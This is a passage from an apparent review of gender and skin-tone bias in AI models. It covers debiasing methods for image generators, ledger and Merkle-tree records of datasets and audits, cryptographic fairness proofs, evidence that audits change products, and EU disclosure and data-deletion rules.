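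For example, if women smile 30 percentage points more often than men in images of doctors and 20 points more often in plain portraits, the job accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap.

All four generators more often showed men doing the work and looking down at it, and women idle or posing for the camera. Men were given the tools of the job, such as a hose or a mop, and watches and glasses that the prompts had not requested. Women smiled more. The gap in posture and activity tended to be larger in jobs with fewer women, but it rarely reversed in jobs where women are the majority. PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations.

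Women also looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across the four generators, and in three of them it was wider for better-paid jobs.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. When Gemini labelled a sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, women were shown performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions, the gap was 19 points. No human checked the labels. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that gaps in tasks and posing appear only once a prompt names a job, but their comparison can't establish this because they defined those gaps as zero for plain portraits.

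The remedy depends on timing. Most of the difference in layout between the man and the woman forms in the first 11–25% of the denoising steps. Early Attribute Marginalization therefore averages the generator's predictions for the two prompts during the early steps, then follows only the prompt the user asked for:

steps 1 to K: prediction = ½ × prediction for "man" + ½ × prediction for "woman"

after step K: prediction = prediction for the requested gender

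In Stable Diffusion 3.5, K was 10 of 28 steps. The structure score in the table covers activity, gaze, body position, framing and objects. A score of 0 means no overall lean towards the way the generator usually shows men or women. The next column gives the sum of the job-related gaps in these features, whichever gender they favour, as a percentage of the original total.

| Generator | Structure score before | Structure score after | Job-related gaps left | Requested gender kept |
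|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100% |

The scores fell by 79–97%, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in them, so the 58–72% reduction in the job-related gaps is a better guide. For example, Fair Diffusion, guided by the concepts POSE had found, lowered the structure score of Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.02, but the gaps added up to 129% of their original total. In one pair, it had swapped the roles, so the woman mopped while the man stood.

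Expression, clothing and jewellery form later, and the score for them fell by only 13–28%. The age gap fell by 29–40%. The share of pairs in which only the woman wore jewellery rose slightly. The improvement came partly from men doing the work less often than before (by 2–6 percentage points) and partly from women doing it more often (by 3–10 points).

The remedy changed the person's perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs. The researchers tried to measure skin colour with the Individual Typology Angle, but it covered only 5–9% of faces and they didn't use it. A developer using this remedy to show women at work would therefore need to check the women's skin tones separately.

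Prompt rewriting increases the number of women by naming their gender, and POSE found women posing when prompts did this. A rewriting system could therefore produce equal numbers of male and female engineers, and score zero for representation bias, while showing most of the men at a machine and many of the women smiling at the camera. Adding a fairness instruction to the prompt removed only 14–18% of the job-related gaps.

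### Detailed prompts and combined attributes

Users often include more than a job in their prompts. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen tested prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat", where the hat has its own gender associations. They compared their method with three existing ones on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lower bias and a higher prompt match are better.

| Method | Bias, plain prompts | Bias, detailed prompts | Match, plain prompts | Match, detailed prompts |
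|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DGDebias | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Their method | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The researchers conclude that existing methods fail on detailed prompts. The averages only partly support this, since SelfDisc and DGDebias hardly reduced bias for plain prompts either, and FairQueue balanced gender for both kinds of prompt but often failed to draw what the prompt described. For individual jobs, though, adding detail can make a large difference. DGDebias cut the bias for "CEO" from 0.91 to 0.04 with plain prompts, but only from 0.92 to 0.61 with detailed ones. Li and colleagues get better results by separating the gender content of words like "pink" from the rest of their meaning and adding it back as needed, but they tested only gender.

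Combining attributes quickly produces too many groups to show a user at once. FairT2I's example uses three genders, seven racial categories and five ages, which make 105 combinations, so a grid of nine pictures can't represent them all. Giving each combination an equal probability guarantees balance only over many requests. There is also little evidence on combinations. The CLIP-guided denoising study shows sample pictures in which its method controls gender and race together, but it gives no scores for them and leaves larger combinations to future work.

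When a prompt describes two people, a correction to the whole picture can't treat them differently. DebFilter changes the embedding of one word, so it can correct each person separately. For "a doctor and a nurse", it turned a male doctor into a woman and a female nurse into a man while keeping the scene. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, without a count of how often it works.

### Hidden associations and visible results

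Critics object that these methods hide a bias the model still has. This is true of prompt rewriting and guidance, which leave the model unchanged. Anyone who runs an open model without the added software gets the original skew, as does a user whose prompt the software fails to recognise. Fine-tuning does change the model, but only for the kinds of prompt and the attributes it covers.

People are affected by the pictures and answers they receive, not by the numbers inside a model, which is a good reason to judge a finished product by its outputs. A model also needs information about gender to draw what a user asks for.

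But the reply works only if the tests cover the outputs that people see. A balanced count for "a photo of a doctor" is weak evidence of balance among doctors in detailed scenes, and no evidence about who is holding the stethoscope. Hidden associations matter in practice because they tend to reappear in outputs the tests didn't cover. They matter more when a developer releases the model's parameters or uses the model to make training data, since other people will then use the model or the data without the original safeguards.

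### What developers disclose

Companies have published some information about their image generators, but the most detailed accounts cover older models. OpenAI's 2023 DALL·E 3 System Card says that ChatGPT rewrites users' prompts and can add specific attributes to the people in them. It also reports that the generator tended by default to show people who looked white, female and young. In 2025 OpenAI said that image generation in GPT-4o was less biased than its earlier tools but still had problems with demographic representation. Google's 2024 report on Imagen 3 did consider skin tone, and found that the model tended towards lighter skin and male faces, though less than Imagen 2 did.

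To judge a mitigation, outsiders would need results from the same prompts with and without it, reported separately for gender and skin tone. Audits such as Balestri's can't provide that comparison because they test only the finished product.

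## Recording datasets and audits on a ledger

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's training data, and a developer could quietly alter a dataset or an unflattering audit after publishing it. Some researchers therefore propose keeping such records on a ledger, where people can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. Many ledgers are blockchains, in which a network of computers holds copies of the same record and agrees on each new entry. A ledger doesn't change the model itself, so it can reduce gender or skin-tone bias only if someone acts on its contents.

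### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into one. Take a dataset of four captions:

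1. "A female engineer tests a pump"
2. "A male engineer checks a valve"
3. "A female nurse reads a chart"
4. "A male nurse measures a dose"

If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, the tree is:

- a = H(caption 1), b = H(caption 2), c = H(caption 3), d = H(caption 4)
- e = H(a ‖ b), f = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(e ‖ f)

The developer publishes only the root. If someone later changes "female" to "male" in caption 1, then a, e and the root all change, and anyone who recomputes the tree will notice. To prove that caption 3 was in the dataset, the developer reveals that caption together with d and e, and the checker calculates the remaining hashes up to the root. For 400 million captions, the proof needs only 29 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

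Suppose the developer had made the engineer in caption 1 male and the nurse in caption 4 female before building the tree. Half the people are still women, so representation bias is zero against a 50/50 target. But both men are now engineers and both women are nurses, so association bias for "engineer" is 1, the maximum, instead of 0. The skewed dataset's root is as valid as the balanced one's, and an auditor can't tell from either root who is in the data.

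### Four claims and the evidence for them

People can use a ledger to support several claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This file is unchanged | A hash that the developer published earlier |
| This file was used in training | Evidence connecting the file to the model's parameters |
| This bias score was computed correctly | The model, test data and scoring program, or a proof that the developer ran them as stated |
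| This model is fair | A choice of measure and target for a particular use, and results that meet it |

A matching hash is strong evidence that a file is unchanged, but it isn't evidence for the other claims. Calculation alone can't settle the last claim, because people disagree about which target is right.

### A ledger of a training run

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, designed a training ledger as part of a system for deciding how much a dataset is worth. It works like this:

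1. Before training, the developer computes a Merkle root from the list of document IDs. The developer also hashes the model's starting parameters together with a random number, which keeps the parameters secret.
2. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer adds an entry. It contains the step number, the IDs of the documents used, the model's test scores and a new hash of its parameters.
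3. The developer links each entry to the one before it:

hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

Changing the third of a thousand entries would change every later link. At the end, the developer publishes the Merkle root, the hashes of the first and last parameters, the number of entries and the last link.

An auditor then recomputes the root from the IDs and replays the chain of links. The auditor also compares the starting and final parameters with their hashes and checks that the recorded scores are consistent with the entries.

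Xu and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't prove that the training happened as recorded. A developer could train on other documents and write a consistent but false ledger afterwards. Putting the final values on a blockchain would at least prove that the ledger existed by a certain date, but the researchers leave that to future work.

Listing documents by ID leaves another gap. If caption 1 is listed only as "document 1", the developer can change the engineer's gender in it without changing the root. Using each document's hash as its ID would prevent this. Lists of image links, such as LAION-400M, have a similar weakness, because the picture at a link can change.

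Xu and colleagues tested their pricing method with a very small classifier and 12 training examples in each of three subjects, and didn't measure bias. A developer could add a bias score to every ledger entry, which would show when in training a skew appeared, but this doesn't require a ledger. The Pythia team published its models' checkpoints and the order of their training data, which made it possible to go back to a checkpoint and change the pronouns in the training data from that point on.

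### Fairness tests on a blockchain

Massaroli, Iara and colleagues (2025), in *A Transparent Fairness Evaluation Protocol for Open-Source Language Model Benchmarking*, ran bias tests from the Internet Computer, a blockchain whose programs can send requests to ordinary web servers. Their program stores the test data, prompts and scoring formulas. It sends each prompt to a Llama, DeepSeek or Mistral model, records the answer and calculates the scores. Anyone can recalculate the scores from the stored answers. Some of the researchers work at FAI3, the organisation that publishes the code.

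One test used 500 prompts based on PISA, an international survey of school students. Each prompt described a student's circumstances, such as race, parents' education and school size, and asked whether the student's reading score was high or low.

| Measure | Llama | DeepSeek | Mistral | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups in the share rated "high" | −0.019 | −0.004 | 0.123 | 0 |
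| Same difference, only among students who really scored high | −0.012 | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Answers that changed when the sensitive attribute changed | 33% | 35% | 56% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 53% | 60% | 51% | 100% |

The paper discusses the changed answers as evidence about gender, but its results table doesn't name the groups compared. DeepSeek rated almost equal shares of the two groups "high", even though more than a third of its answers changed when the attribute did. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Some changes may be random, since the models did little better than chance and a model can answer the same prompt differently when asked again.

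The researchers also used StereoSet and combined its language score (how often a model chooses a meaningful answer) with its stereotype score (ideally 50):

combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

A higher combined score is better.

| | Llama | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language score | 81.1 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Stereotype score | 60.6 | 62.9 | 55.8 |
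| Combined score | 63.8 | 25.6 | 17.0 |
| Combined score, gender items only | 56.3 | 19.3 | 15.5 |

Storing bias scores permanently on a ledger doesn't make them easier to interpret. Massaroli and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek and Mistral are more biased than Llama. But Mistral had the stereotype score closest to 50, and its combined score was low because it so rarely gave a meaningful answer. With Llama's language score, Mistral's combined score would have been about 72, the best of the three. Formatting may be part of the reason. In a separate test with exam questions, 90% of DeepSeek's Portuguese answers didn't fit the required format, and the program counted them as wrong.

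The models ran on servers outside the blockchain, so it holds a reliable record of the answers returned but no proof of which model produced them. A company could answer the test with a less biased model than the one its customers use. The tests also didn't measure skin tone, since StereoSet and the PISA prompts use racial categories.

### The case for ledgers and its limits

The main argument for ledgers is that they make tampering visible. A developer can't quietly delete an unfavorable audit or replace the dataset that an auditor examined. A developer could publish the hash of a bias test before running it, which would prevent a later switch to an easier test. Regulators and companies that don't trust one another could share one record, and its dated entries would help establish who knew about a problem and when.

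Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), writing for the blockchain company Algovera, argue for recording datasets and audits on a ledger in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*. They compare a public record of AI failures to accident reporting in aviation. They also expect datasets to become more diverse if people can sell controlled access to their own data, but they offer no experiment to support this. In an informal survey they cite, 79% of 422 participants in organisations governed through blockchains were men aged 20 to 40, so data from such a group would not be balanced by gender.

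Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) agree in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that ledgers have some uses. For example, a developer can publish the hash of an open model so that users can check that their copy is unmodified. Not all of this requires a blockchain, since websites' security certificates already appear in public logs that work in a similar way.

But they argue in their survey that recording a model's data doesn't make the model trustworthy. A blockchain preserves whatever is entered, true or false, so a record of where data came from doesn't prove that it came from there. A company could also run ten bias tests and record only the best result.

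A model's behaviour depends on its training procedure and computing environment as well as its data, so even a correct record of the data isn't enough to determine how the model will behave. The three CLIP designs that Birhane and colleagues compared on LAION-400M could all have had the same Merkle root in their records, yet they differed greatly in how often they labelled Black men as criminals.

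Allen and colleagues conclude that blockchains don't inherently reduce algorithmic bias, and that the effect of greater transparency on models' outputs "remains unclear". Several of them work at blockchain companies and so had little reason to understate the technology's benefits, which makes this conclusion more persuasive.

A permanent record can also outlast the model it describes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeatedly asked language models from five providers whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The audit took 13 months and 248,400 requests. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn another from the service used for the audit. The remaining model had the same name but a significantly different pattern of bias.

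One bias, a preference for founders from elite universities, persisted throughout, although its size changed. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, while providers promised in their policies at most six months' notice of model changes. Facchini recommends that every model answer identify the exact version that produced it, and that changes to the model trigger new audits. A ledger could store those version numbers, but only the provider can supply them.

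### Cryptographic proofs

Other methods try to connect the training data to the model, or to prove that a fairness calculation is correct. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the fact that models do slightly better on text they have just trained on:

memorisation of an example = average error on unseen examples − error on that example

The developer gives a checker the training data, code and saved checkpoints. The checker samples about 1% of the examples and tests whether the model's memorisation of them jumps at the checkpoint right after it supposedly trained on them. If something looks wrong, the checker repeats that part of the training.

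The developer must also derive the random order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one caption would then scramble the whole order, making it very hard to later invent a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the new tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any repeated training. The tests are not a mathematical proof, and the checker has to see the developer's confidential data and parameters. They can also miss small additions to the data, which matters for bias because Nadkarni and colleagues changed OLMo's gender bias by altering less than 1% of the tokens in part of its training text.

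A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use such proofs in a system called ZkAudit:

1. The developer publishes hashes of the training data and the final parameters.
2. The developer proves that training on that data produced those parameters.
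3. An auditor requests a calculation, such as the share of each demographic group in the data.
4. The developer publishes the answer with a proof that it comes from the same data and model.

Proving one training step of a small image classifier on a single picture took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The researchers reported a cost of $108 for a demographic audit, but they tested the audit on 1,020 pictures of flowers. At the same price per picture, auditing LAION-400M would cost over $40 million.

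ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data, and a correct proof can still contain a wrong count. For example, if a classifier overstates the share of dark-skinned people, a developer could prove that the classifier produced that figure.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) produces a certificate for a model's decision about one person. It calculates how far the person's other details could change, with gender set to any value, before the decision might change. The developer first commits to one set of parameters, so customers can check that the developer used the same model for everyone.

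The researchers tested it on networks with two small hidden layers. The largest network had eight units in one layer and two in the other. Two of the three datasets used gender as the sensitive attribute. The third, a loan dataset, used foreign-worker status. A certificate for that dataset took about 1.17 minutes to produce and 43.5 kilobytes to store.

A certificate of this kind doesn't rule out discrimination through a proxy. If a bank's model rejects everyone who works part-time, changing an applicant's gender doesn't affect the decision, so the model can get a good certificate even if most part-time applicants are women.

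*FairZK* (2025) reports producing a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It saves time by bounding unfairness using the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, instead of proving the results of a test on a particular dataset. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 150 times larger.

Proofs that a large language model produced a given answer are becoming more practical, but Allen and colleagues still consider them an early-stage technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters and proposes secure hardware instead. Such hardware isolates a program while it runs and signs a statement identifying the program. Running a bias test this way could close the gap in Massaroli and colleagues' design by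 showing which model gave the answers. But auditors have to trust the hardware, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

### Evidence that audits change products

No published experiment appears to have measured gender or skin-tone bias before and after a developer began recording audits on a ledger. Massaroli and colleagues measured bias but didn't try to reduce it. There is better evidence that publishing an audit, with or without a ledger, can lead companies to improve their products.

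In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test on new versions of the three products named in the original audit and on products from two other companies. The table shows how often each product got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong.

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
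| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released improved versions within about seven months. The two newly tested products did worse, which suggests that the publicity mattered. However, the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the companies might have improved anyway, and they knew what kind of test to expect. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that an audit would make an image generator depict fewer engineers as men.

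In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues list MegaFace, Tiny Images and LAION-5B among the datasets withdrawn after audits. Withdrawal can stop new uses, but it doesn't correct models already trained on the data.

A company may also fix only what the audit measured. Facchini cites Mejia and Parker's study of ride-sharing platforms that had changed what drivers could see before accepting a passenger. The researchers no longer found discrimination at the request stage, but they found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

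An audit can't create public pressure if nobody publishes it. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to post the results of a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audits. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether it covers their software.

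A ledger could make it harder for a company to withdraw a bad result and easier to check that a second audit used the same questions on a new version of the model. Customers, journalists or regulators would still have to respond to the results.

### Datasheets and disclosure rules

A datasheet describes how and why someone made a dataset, what it contains and which uses are suitable. It can include the information about people that a Merkle root lacks. Díaz and colleagues organise this information around who is in the data, what content it has and how the two are associated. Counting men and women by occupation would reveal the skew in the four captions, which overall counts would miss. A developer could also put the dataset's root in the datasheet, so readers can check which version it describes.

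The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers list the main public datasets, other types of source and the web domains that supplied the most content, but they don't have to report counts of people by gender or skin tone. The duty began in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

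The Act also requires technical documentation, which Díaz and colleagues note must cover "methods to detect identifiable biases". Developers give this to regulators on request, so the public may never see it. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation but not from the public summary.

Measuring bias often requires sensitive labels. EU data-protection law gives special protection to information about racial or ethnic origin, but not to gender. Skin tone isn't listed either, although a record of it may reveal someone's ethnic origin. A developer in Europe can therefore usually label gender under the ordinary rules for personal data, but needs a special exception to label race, and possibly skin tone.

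Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models.

### Permanent records and the right to deletion

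The same article requires developers to keep this data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. A public ledger listing each person's ethnicity would conflict with both conditions. Most blockchains do not let anyone remove an old entry, but Europeans can often ask an organisation to delete their personal data, and the people photographed for FHIBE can withdraw their pictures at any time.

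The usual solution is to store the data elsewhere and put only its hash on the ledger. But someone can work out a record from its hash if there are few possible records. If each record contains one of two genders, one of ten Monk skin tones and one of 1,000 occupations, there are only 20,000 possible records. A computer could hash all of them in less than a second and find the one that matches.

Adding a long, secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents this. When someone withdraws, the developer deletes the photograph, its labels and the random number. The remaining hash is practically impossible to connect to the person, and auditors can still use it to recompute the Merkle root. But they can no longer check the photograph's labels, so they can't fully repeat an old bias audit. The law may still be an obstacle. In draft guidelines from 2025, the European Data Protection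 Board warned that a hash can itself be personal data, and advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection principles.

Deleting a photograph from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it. A training ledger like Xu and colleagues' could help, because its entries list the documents used at each step. The developer could find the last checkpoint before the model saw the photograph and resume training from there without it, although this could take a lot of computation for a large model.

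Publishing only totals for each group avoids many of these problems and is enough to calculate representation bias. But a total can still identify someone if the group has only one or two people. Dividing a dataset like FHIBE by several attributes at once produces many such groups, so a developer would have to merge some of them before publishing, which could hide the rare combinations that most need checking.
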